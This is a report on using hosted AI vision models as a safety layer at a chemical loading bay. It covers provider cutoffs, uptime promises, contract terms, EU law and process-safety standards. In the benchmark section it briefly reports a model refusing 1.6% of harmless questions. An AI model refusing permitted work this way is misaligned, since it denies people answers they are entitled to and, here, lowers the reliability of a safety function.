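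Providers also exclude whole countries. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China and other unsupported places that it would block their API traffic from 9 July, giving them about two weeks' notice. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. Under that rule, a loading bay in Rotterdam could lose access to its model because a Chinese group bought its parent company, even if nothing had changed at the site or in Dutch law and the safety engineers had no advance notice of the sale.

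A purely commercial dispute can have the same effect. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a company that makes AI coding software, less than five days' notice that it would withdraw nearly all the computing capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf for Claude 3 models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

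Windsurf found some capacity at other hosts and let customers use their own Anthropic keys. The OpenAI deal collapsed, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained its access. The developers who used Windsurf had done nothing to cause the loss of access. If the bay's integrator holds the account, a rumour about who might buy the integrator could likewise be enough to end the bay's service.

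| Case | Who decided | Notice to users | Scope | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department, with Anthropic deciding how to comply | About an hour | All customers worldwide | 18 to 19 days for Fable 5 | Negotiation by Anthropic; a customer's lawsuit |
| Supply-chain designation, 2026 | US Defense Department and the president | Up to six months to phase out | Military and other federal users | Still in court in late June | Lawsuits by Anthropic |
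| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | One company's accounts | About 8 days | Petition to an Indian court |
| OpenAI's country block, 2024 | OpenAI | About two weeks | API users in unsupported countries | Open-ended | Another supplier |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | Anthropic | Little or none | Companies mostly owned from unsupported countries | Open-ended | A change of owner or supplier |
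| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic | Under five days | Most of one integrator's direct capacity | About six weeks | Other hosts; customers' own keys |

Apart from the Pentagon's phase-out, none of these cutoffs gave users as much as three weeks' notice. How long they lasted is less alarming, but it is a poor guide to future cases because Nayara and Anthropic were both large enough to get a quick hearing.

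### Domestic hosting

Companies and governments outside the United States often respond to such cases by asking for hosting at home. This can mean using computers in their own country or using a provider under their own government's authority, and the June order shows the difference. Renting an American company's data centre in Rotterdam would not have preserved access, because Amazon withdrew the models in every region. Access depends on which government can give orders to the company that controls the model. American operators also lost access, even though they used a domestic provider on domestic computers under their own government.

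Domestic hosting protects against a foreign government's order only if a company outside that government's reach holds the weights and has the right to run them. The operator can then sue in its own country's courts, and that country's regulator could require the provider to give notice before cutting off a safety function. Some operators need local processing anyway, like the developer of the Canadian wellness app that could not use Google's recommended replacements.

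The operator is still exposed to its own government, which may be just as worried about hackers. The operator also depends indirectly on foreign chips. As HSF Kramer notes, US export controls had mostly dealt with chips and computing hardware before June, and BIS has sent Nvidia the same kind of letter about sales to China. But chips already installed keep working after an embargo, so although the provider would struggle to expand or replace broken machines, the operator would have months or years to plan.

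A domestic provider may also be less reliable from day to day. Suppose a foreign API is unavailable 0.06% of the time, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, and that a government cuts it off once in ten years for 19 days. If the bay kept loading throughout, the average contribution to the PFD would be

0.0006 + (1/10) × (19/365) = 0.0058

A domestic provider would need to be available more than 99.4% of the time to do better, and Anthropic only just managed that in September. The rate of one order in ten years is a guess, because there has been only one such order. If the site stops loading after 10 minutes without an answer, the second term falls to almost zero and the foreign API is clearly the safer choice. Domestic hosting at the bay would therefore mostly protect production.

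An emergency call centre can't stop taking calls, so it is exposed for all 19 days, and the case for domestic hosting is much stronger. That case is weaker if the data centre is in the same city as the call centre, because a single storm could both cause a surge in calls and disable the data centre.

### Open models and safety exemptions

An open-weight model on the operator's own computer is the only arrangement that no outsider can switch off remotely. A government can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, and US export rules generally exempt software that its makers have distributed widely. The bay doesn't need capabilities such as hacking, so losing access to the newest hosted models does no harm if a small open model passes the 750 test clips.

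In exchange, the operator takes over the provider's work of repairing the computer, keeping a spare and fixing security faults in the software. The model's developer may decide not to publish the next version, and the operator's own government may forbid the model. Several governments have barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from official devices, and many of the best open models are Chinese. Such a ban would force the operator to replace the model, but it would not stop the valve from closing that night. Access to an open model on another company's servers is less secure because that company can suspend the account, though the operator could move the same weights to a different host.

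Exemptions for safety uses would let operators keep using the hosted model. The list attached to the letter of 26 June shows that a government can write one, but that list took two weeks and the bay has 12 seconds, so an exemption would have to exist before the order to be useful. Operators could register their safety functions with the provider in advance, and the provider could restrict those accounts to a fixed instruction and a one-word answer. A thief who stole the bay's key could then ask only whether a picture showed a gas cloud, so officials would have little reason to cut off the account.

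The table shows whether each arrangement would probably keep the bay's model running.

| Arrangement | Foreign government orders the model off | Foreign sanctions on the operator | Provider ends the service for business reasons | Operator's own government bans the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign provider's data centre in the operator's country | No | No | No | No |
| Domestic provider with its own model | Yes | Probably | No | No |
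| Open model on another company's servers | Probably | Depends on the host | Yes, after moving to a new host | No |
| Open model on the operator's computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the operator complies |
| Hosted model with a registered exemption | If the government honours it | No | No | If the exemption covers it |

A registered exemption would be cheapest for an operator that already uses a hosted model, but no government has offered one. It would also have to require the provider to keep the model loaded for a few small customers after everyone else had left. Doing so for 19 days would cost about $23,000, at the earlier estimate of $50 an hour for chips. Anthropic could easily afford that for one model, but it would first need to agree with the government on which accounts to leave on, and in June it had only a few hours to do so.

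## What contracts and the law require of the provider

Anthropic's standard terms allowed it to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without compensating customers for the resulting harm. The *Commercial Terms of Service* let Anthropic suspend access whenever it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service, and they exclude liability for the consequences. Operators have little more recourse after an ordinary outage, a late response or a change of model.

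### Uptime promises and who gets them

A service-level agreement (SLA) is a provider's promise to meet a stated level of service and to compensate the customer if it falls short. Many API customers don't have one. Anthropic's standard terms offer the service "as available", with no uptime figure. OpenAI writes in *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* that it "will be publishing SLAs".

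OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* already lists 99.9% uptime for a faster, more expensive service that customers can choose for each request. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly while Fast mode is performing poorly, OpenAI may move some requests to the ordinary service, according to the *Fast mode FAQ*. Each reply includes the name of the tier that served it, so the bay could log how often its requests are moved.

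OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* promises the same 99.9% to enterprise customers who reserve capacity on one version of a model for at least 30 days. One unit of GPT-5.4 mini capacity, 50,000 tokens a minute, costs $100 a day. If a frame and its instruction take 1,500 tokens, the bay's 12 calls a minute use 18,000, so one unit would be enough. OpenAI sells this tier only for models released before GPT-5.6, and its *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes a separate way to reserve capacity on newer ones.

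The table shows how much of the bay's allowed PFD of 0.01 each provider could use up while just keeping its promise.

| Service | Uptime promise | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Share of the bay's allowed PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard terms | None | No limit | No limit |
| OpenAI, Fast mode or Scale Tier | 99.9% | 43 minutes | 10% |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 50% |
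| Google Cloud, models with a shorter life | 95% | 36 hours | 500% |
| Amazon, reserved capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.5%, as a target | 3.6 hours | 50% |

The Google figures come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on 30 June 2026. The 95% exception was new. The version from six weeks earlier, titled *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, promised 99.5% for every model it covered.

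Amazon's figure comes from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). Bedrock is the part of Amazon's cloud that serves AI models. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* commits AWS only to "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach its uptime percentages, which apply separately to each region. Microsoft has for some years offered 99.9% uptime on the OpenAI models it serves through Azure.

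### What counts as downtime

Google Cloud defines downtime as a period of at least five consecutive minutes in which server errors (codes 500 to 599) stay above 5% of valid requests. At the bay's 12 calls a minute, one server error in each of five consecutive minutes would count as downtime.

Shorter outages don't count. If the bay's assumed 778 minutes of downtime in 90 days came as about 195 outages of four minutes each, they would add 0.006 to the PFD, but Google's formula would still give 100% uptime.

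Late answers don't count either if the customer caused the error by setting a deadline shorter than the server's default. The bay's controller has to stop waiting after 12 seconds, and Google could treat that deadline as the customer's choice.

The formula also excludes error codes in the 400s, which include rate-limit errors and the 404 that Anthropic returned for Fable 5 in June. If Google withdrew a Gemini model in the same way, 19 days without it would not count as downtime.

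Uptime measured from response codes does not count wrong answers as failures. If a fault makes the model answer "no release" to every frame, each reply still arrives promptly with the code for success, so measured uptime is 100% while the bay's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1. The provider can count codes automatically, but it cannot tell whether a frame showed gas. A promise about accuracy would need a measure that both sides could check, such as a maximum number of misses on a set of test clips.

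The published promises on speed are no more useful to the bay. Google's promise covers three Gemini 2.5 models, and only for customers who reserve capacity. It measures how fast the model writes between the first visible token and the last, which leaves out time spent queueing and reasoning. It also excludes answers of 75 tokens or fewer, so the bay's one-word verdicts would not count. OpenAI lists no speed promise for GPT-6 or later models. For earlier models, only some enterprise agreements give credits for missed speed targets.

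### The credit for a 13-hour outage

Suppose the bay uses Gemini through Google Cloud, pays $2,000 a month and loses the service completely for 13 hours in a 30-day month. The month has 720 hours, so the uptime is

(720 − 13)/720 = 98.19%

Google credits 10% of the month's bill for uptime from 99.0% to just under 99.5%, 25% from 95.0% to just under 99.0%, and 50% below that. The bay is in the middle band:

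$2,000 × 0.25 = $500

If closing the bay costs $2,000 an hour in lost business, the 13-hour outage costs $26,000, or 52 times the credit. If the outage lasted all month, the loss would be $1.44 million and the credit only $1,000.

To receive the $500, the operator has to claim it within 30 days and send log files that show when the service was down. Google then deducts the $500 from future bills, and the operator has no other remedy for the missed target.

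Credits give the provider a reason to prevent outages. A quarter of a month's revenue from every affected customer would be a serious loss for Google, even though a $500 credit matters little to the bay's operator. But the provider can also choose to pay the credits and accept the outages. If its uptime were 99.2% every month, it would in effect be selling the service at a 10% discount, while missing answers used up 80% of the bay's allowed PFD.

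An operator who enters 0.001 in the PFD calculation because a contract promises 99.9% availability is using a sales term as a measurement. That number should come from the bay's own log of usable answers. The SLA can help in choosing between providers, but it can't show whether an outage will coincide with a release, and a service credit doesn't restore the safety function.

### Suspension, changes and liability

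The table compares two sets of standard terms. OpenAI's terms come from its services agreement of May 2025. The January 2026 version keeps the clauses on updates and lost profits, according to extracts on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | Must match the documentation in all material respects | No warranty |
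| Changes | Email notice if an update materially reduces functionality; the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave | May change the terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes |
| Grounds for suspension | Law, breach by the customer, security emergency | Law, breach, attack or other risk, a material rise in costs, or loss of a supplier |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, but none if necessary | Reasonable efforts |
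| Ending the contract | After an uncorrected breach or insolvency | For any reason on 30 days' notice; immediately if the law forbids the service |
| Liability cap | 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |
| Lost profits | Generally excluded | Excluded |

OpenAI's terms are better for an operator on most of these points. The warranty is a real promise, though no provider's documentation states how often a model recognises a gas cloud. The clause on changes gives the customer only a right to leave. The bay would have five business days to decide whether to do so, but would need 22 weeks to validate another model.

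Anthropic may suspend service when a supplier fails it. If a cloud company cut Anthropic off, Anthropic could therefore cut off the bay and owe the bay nothing, which is a contractual version of the shared-cause problem. Anthropic may also end the contract on 30 days' notice, less than the 60 days it promises before retiring a model.

At $2,000 a month, the cap on either company's liability would be $24,000, which is less than the $26,000 cost of the 13-hour closure. The bay probably couldn't recover even that much, because most of the cost is lost business, which both contracts normally exclude.

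The customer can also be liable to the provider. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI for third-party claims related to the customer's application, and the liability cap doesn't apply. If a driver injured at the bay sued OpenAI, the company that holds the account might have to pay OpenAI's lawyers and any damages. Anthropic has a similar right when the claim concerns use that violates its usage policy, so the operator needs to know whether the model's use at the bay complies.

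### Rules on safety uses

As designed, the bay breaks Anthropic's *Usage Policy* because a lost connection leaves the valve open. The policy has special rules for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval, including equipment that controls hazardous chemicals or triggers emergency shutoffs. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. A qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. Limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model.

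These rules would do more for the driver's safety than any of the uptime promises, because they account for the service sometimes failing. They are also recent. The present policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. In an update the year before, Anthropic had limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing products, which would have left out the bay.

However, the policy exempts systems that monitor or report on equipment without controlling it. An operator could avoid the rules by connecting the cameras to a control-room screen instead of the valve, even though the bay might depend on the model as much as before.

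OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include critical infrastructure and product safety components, so the ban probably covers a valve that closes without anyone checking. But human review would use up much of the bay's 12 seconds, and a missed release is far more dangerous than a needless closure. Anthropic's requirement that the valve close when answers stop suits this kind of function better.

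OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, with written terms if needed. The bay's operator would do well to ask for one before installation, because OpenAI may suspend a customer for breaking its policies. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also state that the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, which matters for a support chatbot that looks for signs of a mental-health crisis.

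The big cloud companies have long had broader warnings in their general terms. Google Cloud has barred uses in which a failure could be expected to cause death or injury. Amazon has said that its AI services are not meant for hazardous environments. Microsoft has told customers to design their systems so that a failure of its products doesn't reduce safety below a reasonable level. An operator who buys Claude or GPT through one of these companies has to follow both the cloud company's rules and the model developer's.

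### Buying through an integrator

Most operators would buy the bay's system as a finished product from an integrator, which holds the account with the provider. The operator would have a contract only with the integrator, but the provider's restrictions would still apply to the operator. For example, Anthropic applies its usage policy to the end users of products that contain Claude, and requires its customers to warn their users that output may be false.

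The provider's promises cover only the integrator. When a reseller is involved, every mention of "Customer" in Google Cloud's SLA means the reseller. If the integrator runs 50 bays on one account with a monthly bill of $100,000, it receives a $25,000 credit for the 13-hour outage. The 50 operators lose $1.3 million between them and receive only what their own contracts provide.

The provider's notices also go only to the integrator. OpenAI emails the address on the account when it reduces functionality. If the integrator took two weeks to pass on Anthropic's 60-day notice of a model retirement, the operator would have 46 days left.

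An integrator can also promise its customers more uptime than its supplier promises it. For example, it might offer operators 99.9% uptime on a system that runs on Anthropic's API, whose standard terms don't promise any uptime. If uptime fell below 99.9% in a given month, the integrator would owe compensation to all its customers at once and could recover nothing from Anthropic. A small integrator might go bankrupt, and operators would then lose both their compensation and the company that maintains their software.

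The provider may need approval to offer its service. Anthropic forbids resale without its express agreement, and OpenAI requires its approval for services that give other companies direct access to its models. Both let customers build the models into their own products, so an ordinary integrator should be within the terms, but a relay that only forwards frames might not be. Before buying, the operator can ask for proof of approval and the relevant parts of the provider's contract.

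### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help is also high-risk. An EU city that copied New Orleans's screening of crash calls would have to follow these rules. A model used in a chemical loading bay is not on the list, but it could still be high-risk if it formed part of a regulated product, such as some pressure equipment, that needs an independent assessment before sale.

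The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Most of the duties fall on the company that puts the finished system on the market, which at the bay would be the integrator. It must make the system accurate and robust, and the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do so. Article 25 requires the integrator and the model's provider to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply.

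This gives the integrator a legal reason to ask for notice of changes, but the Act sets no minimum for notice, uptime or the life of a model. A provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its AI system also may not have to hand over documentation when someone else turns the system into a high-risk one, so the integrator could lose the provider's help when it needs it most.

The EU AI Act already requires companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to tell firms building on those models about the models' capabilities and limits. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025.

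### Financial resilience law

Banks have much stronger rights under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers and many other financial firms. It requires them to put certain clauses in their contracts with technology suppliers. A bank that can't get these clauses shouldn't sign, so a provider that wants banks as customers has to accept them.

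For a function that is critical or important to the bank, the contract must include:

- precise performance targets, with numbers
- notice of any development that could materially affect the service
- a duty on the supplier to keep contingency plans and test them
- rights for the bank and its regulator to inspect and audit the supplier
- a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere

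The contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract the work and on what conditions. This addresses the integrator problem because the bank can require subcontractors to meet the same standards.

European supervisors also oversee the suppliers on which the financial sector depends most. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A supplier that doesn't cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

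With equivalent rights, the bay's operator could write the 12-second limit into the contract and keep the old model running through a transition period. DORA would not guarantee a reliable service, though. It doesn't prescribe an uptime or stop a foreign government from ordering a shutdown, and one bank's auditors are unlikely to learn much about a giant cloud company's internal operations. It mainly gives every bank, including small ones, contract terms that only the largest customers could otherwise demand.

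### Other sectors and injured people

The NIS2 cybersecurity directive, an EU law weaker than DORA, covers most medium-sized and large firms in the chemical industry, energy, transport, water, health and some other sectors. Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024, though many were late. These firms must manage risks from their suppliers and plan for continuity, but NIS2 does not list compulsory contract clauses as DORA does. A separate directive, Seveso III, makes operators of hazardous sites responsible for preventing major accidents, whatever their suppliers have promised. The United States has no equivalent of DORA for chemical plants.

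Injured people will soon have a clearer claim under the EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product even when customers use it over a network. A driver injured at a new bay could claim against the maker of the system or of a defective component, and no contract can remove that right. The model's provider could argue that the integrator had designed the system badly, for instance by letting the valve stay open when the model stopped responding.

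Companies can't use these rules to recover business losses, so the operator can't recover its $26,000 under them. If the driver won damages from OpenAI, the indemnity in OpenAI's agreement might require the integrator to reimburse OpenAI.

### Clauses an operator can ask for

Providers change their terms for some buyers. Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions for certain government customers. A 2024 agreement between OpenAI and US government buyers appears to hold the buyers to the policies in force when they signed, so later changes wouldn't bind them. An OpenAI staff member said in the developer forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA* that speed guarantees typically go to larger customers who deal with the sales team.

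| Clause | What the bay needs | Who gets something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of change | 26 weeks before a retirement; advance warning of new filters, routing or hardware | OpenAI customers, for most retirements; banks, for changes that affect the service |
| Version retention | The tested model stays available until its replacement has passed | Scale Tier customers reserve one version, but only while OpenAI sells it |
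| Approved use | Written consent to the safety function, and no new policy without agreement | Some government buyers; partners with an exception from OpenAI |
| On-site operation | A copy of the model on the site's computers, with the right to keep running it | Mostly governments and large companies |
| Audit | Records of changes and failures, and a right to test | Banks; other OpenAI customers can request a security audit report once a year |
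| Exit help | Service continues for 22 weeks after either side ends the contract | Banks |

Amazon's SLAs don't cover services that run locally on Outposts, the equipment it installs at customers' sites, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. That is fair, since Amazon can't control the site's electricity, but it means that on top of the price of on-site operation, the operator has to maintain uptime itself.

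Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given cloud customers in the EU the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice, and the old provider must keep the service running during the move. The Act probably covers hosted models too. But it is mainly about moving data, and the normal transition lasts at most 30 days, so it wouldn't keep a retired model available for 22 weeks.

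An operator that spends $24,000 a year on a single bay has almost no bargaining power. An integrator with 50 such bays spends $1.2 million and might get a named contact and longer notice. Operators could also negotiate through a trade association, which could offer providers one standard contract for a whole industry instead of hundreds of individual requests.

The operator should probably first ask for a clause requiring notice of a model's retirement, because it places little burden on the provider. Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days is shorter than the bay's 22-week validation, but a notice period of 26 weeks would cover it. The operator should have the notice sent to its own safety engineers as well as to the integrator, and should make the integrator's contract last at least as long as the validation.

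## How industrial safety practice limits reliance on a component

A longer notice period would give the operator time to validate a new model, but no contract can prevent an outage or a wrong answer. Process plants have always had to work with parts that fail. They layer protections so that people are harmed only if every one fails at once, and they limit how much of the risk reduction can depend on an unreliable part.

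### Layers of protection

Engineers draw these protections as rings around the process. The innermost ring is the ordinary control system, which keeps flows, temperatures and pressures in their normal range. If it fails, an alarm alerts an operator, who must act. If that also fails, a safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state. This is its only function, and it has its own sensors, logic and valves. A physical device such as a relief valve opens under pressure, without electricity or software. The outer rings are measures that limit the harm from a release, such as water sprays and the fire brigade.

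In a podcast, the safety consultancy Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater, a furnace with liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and may burst. The control system can turn the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes and avoids a slow, expensive restart. An alarm warns staff when the tubes are hot, giving them a chance to step in. If neither works, a safety instrumented system cuts off the fuel.

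If the layers are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of their PFDs. Two layers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred. A mediocre component can therefore be very useful as one layer among several, but this also tempts designers to claim more risk reduction from it than is justified.

### The tenfold limit

IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for an ordinary control system to a factor of 10, which means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. Clause 9.4.2 of the first edition required the factor to be below 10 (IEC, 2003). Clause 9.3.2 of the second edition, from 2016, allows exactly 10, according to Kenexis, whose president sits on a committee that develops the standard. An operator who wants to claim more has to design the control system to the same requirements as a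 safety system.

Caution is needed partly because the control system itself often causes the problem. If a faulty flow sensor lets too little liquid reach a heater's tubes, the same sensor can't be relied on to detect the low flow.

A person responding to an alarm gets about the same credit. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that a person in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, or one in a hundred at best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* treats an alarm that provides more than a tenfold reduction in risk as a safety instrumented system, with the design and testing that involves. A person at the loading bay would have to share 12 seconds with the model, which is too little time to justify even the tenfold figure.

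HSE's guidance, which draws on IEC 61508, does not allow a claimed dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for a continuously operating control system outside the safety regime.

Both standards also require the designer to look for anything that could defeat several layers at once. The IEC 61511 assessment covers whether the layers are independent, use different technology, are physically separate, and have common-cause failures. HSE adds shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff, and suggests choosing different technology, manufacturers or software where two electronic systems protect against the same hazard.

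The second edition of IEC 61511 also limits an operator to claiming two layers that run through the control system, or one if a fault in that system started the problem, unless the system meets the full standard. In the heater example, if a control fault cuts the flow, the operator can claim the alarm or the minimum flame, but not both.

A standby controller also does not count as independent of the controller it backs up. Kenexis explains that the standby takes over only after the system has detected a failure, so an undetected fault leaves the faulty controller in control. The bay's backup provider has the same weakness if it takes over only when the primary provider stops answering, because a model that reports "no release" during a release would not trigger the switch. Sending every frame to both models and comparing the answers would be closer to true redundancy.

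### The loading bay with and without a gas detector

Suppose first that the cameras and the hosted model are the bay's only protection. The operator might have a call log and 1,500 test clips that suggest a PFD of 0.008, below the target of 0.01. IEC 61511 would still not let the operator claim a PFD below 0.1, because nobody designed the provider's service to the standard. The operator would therefore have to assume an unstopped release every 50 years on average, instead of the one every 500 years that the target allows.

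Now add a gas detector wired directly to the valve, with a PFD of 0.01 for the whole chain. The detector meets the target alone. If the cameras were an independent layer with a PFD of 0.1, the combined PFD would be

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

But both layers close the same valve, which sticks on one demand in 200. That accounts for 0.005 of the detector chain's 0.01, and the cameras can't help when it happens. They can only make up for failures in the other 0.005:

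0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055

The cameras therefore cut unstopped releases by a little under half. To cut them by nine-tenths, the operator would have to install a second valve for the cameras.

| Protection at the bay | PFD | Average time between unstopped releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 years |
| Cameras alone, with the most credit allowed | 0.1 | 50 years |
| Gas detector alone | 0.01 | 500 years |
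| Gas detector and cameras, same valve | 0.0055 | about 910 years |
| Gas detector and cameras, separate valves | 0.001 | 5,000 years |

Even a PFD of 0.1 may be too optimistic for a hosted model. The limit was written for control systems on the operator's site. HSE counts everything a safety function needs, including utilities such as electricity, as part of the safety-related system. On that reading, the bay's safety system includes the internet connection, the integrator's server and the provider's router, classifiers and chips.

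According to Kenexis, a layer must also address the specific hazard and be independent, auditable, regularly tested, secure against tampering and subject to management of change before an operator can claim credit for it. The bay's operator can lock the controller's cabinet and stage a release to test the cameras, but can't audit the provider or approve changes to the provider's router. A strict safety engineer would therefore give the cameras no credit.

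### Errors that perfect availability would leave

Even if a provider never had an outage, its model would still sometimes misread a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often leading models fail on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and asked 18 models each question six times.

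The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

The bay needs two correct answers in a row, not 16, and gets up to four frames in which to find them if the model answers within 2 seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, it would fail to produce two correct answers in a row on only 0.14% of releases. However, its errors were anything but independent. It got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, hardly more than on a single try, so on the remaining 2.1% it was wrong every time. If it misread releases that consistently,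 model errors alone would contribute

0.021

to the PFD, more than twice the bay's allowance.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for the bay. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their questions don't represent ordinary work. Successive frames of a growing cloud also differ more than repeated attempts at one picture. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a second frame will correct a mistake in the first, so the operator should test the two-frame logic on whole clips instead of multiplying single-frame error rates.

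The kinds of error are also discouraging for a camera system. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In 16% of the cases where a model failed a question, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, as a cloud behind a tanker would be. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

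There is a trade-off between speed and accuracy here. Claude Haiku 5.5 answers fast enough for the bay when reasoning is off or set to low effort. Even at its highest effort in the exam, it scored only 26% for consistency on visual questions, compared with 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Refusals also reduced accuracy somewhat, as Claude Opus 5.5 declined 1.6% of its attempts although the questions were harmless.

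People also make mistakes. Single volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, worse than the best models on one try. But before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard, people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and logical ones, while models showed the reverse pattern. A person looking at the bay may therefore catch what a model misses, if there is time.

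Two models are less likely to make up for each other's failures than if those failures were independent. In groups of questions that at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. An operator who sends every frame to two providers therefore can't assume that the two models' mistakes are independent. A gas detector samples the air instead of analyzing an image, so it meets HSE's recommendation to use a different technology.

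### Advice from security agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. They wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods.

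This sentence covers the bay if its vision model is one of the large models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which are language models that also accept images. It may not cover a small image classifier on the site's own controller, because the guidance lists keeping equipment in a known safe state as one use of such local models.

NSA (2025) summarises the agencies' advice to operators as using AI in plants only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies first ask operators to check whether an established technology would do the job, which at the bay suggests using the gas detector. Where a plant does use AI, the process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and the operator should set thresholds in advance for when that happens. The agencies also want a person involved before AI actively controls equipment.

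Operators should also ask vendors whether their products can run on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. A hosted model by definition can't, so asking would rule out the bay's design early. The guidance also warned that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government against the customer's interests. Six months later, the order on Claude Fable 5 showed that this risk applies to American customers as well as foreign ones.

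The agencies prefer a site to push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing access to the site. The bay partly complies, because its software opens each connection and the provider can't start one. But the answer that comes back can still close the valve or leave it open, so an attacker who took over the integrator's server could hide a release without logging in to the site. Equipment that only lets data out would prevent this, but it would also block the model's answers. The cameras would then be part of a monitoring system whose warnings reach staff by some other path.

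The guidance is not legally binding. Its practical effect comes after an accident, when an investigator is likely to ask why the site used a language model against the advice of nine government agencies.

In March 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a more open position on a related question in its guidance to operators on moving SCADA to the cloud. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software staff use to watch and control equipment across a site or network. Walker (2024), in *Cyber Resilience*, told water utilities that the guidance doesn't settle whether the cloud is right for every operator.

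The guidance describes several arrangements, according to Industrial Cyber's *UK's NCSC guides migrating SCADA systems to cloud for OT organizations*. A plant can move everything to the cloud, including control, or send only measurements there for analysis and keep control on site. It can also split control between the cloud and the site, or keep a cloud system in reserve for emergencies. The loading bay splits control, since the decision to close the valve is made off site and a local controller moves the valve.

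Whichever arrangement they choose, operators have to plan how to regain local control of critical functions if the cloud or the connection to it fails. The NCSC also warns about suppliers that own the cloud accounts of many customers, because one break-in could affect all of them. An integrator with 50 bays on a single account would be an example.

NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 with several of the same partners, includes an isolation plan among its eight principles. A plant under cyberattack may need to disconnect from outside networks immediately. If the hosted model is the bay's only protection against releases, disconnecting removes that protection, so staff must stop loading first. A bay with a wired gas detector can keep loading while disconnected.

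### Standards for AI in safety functions

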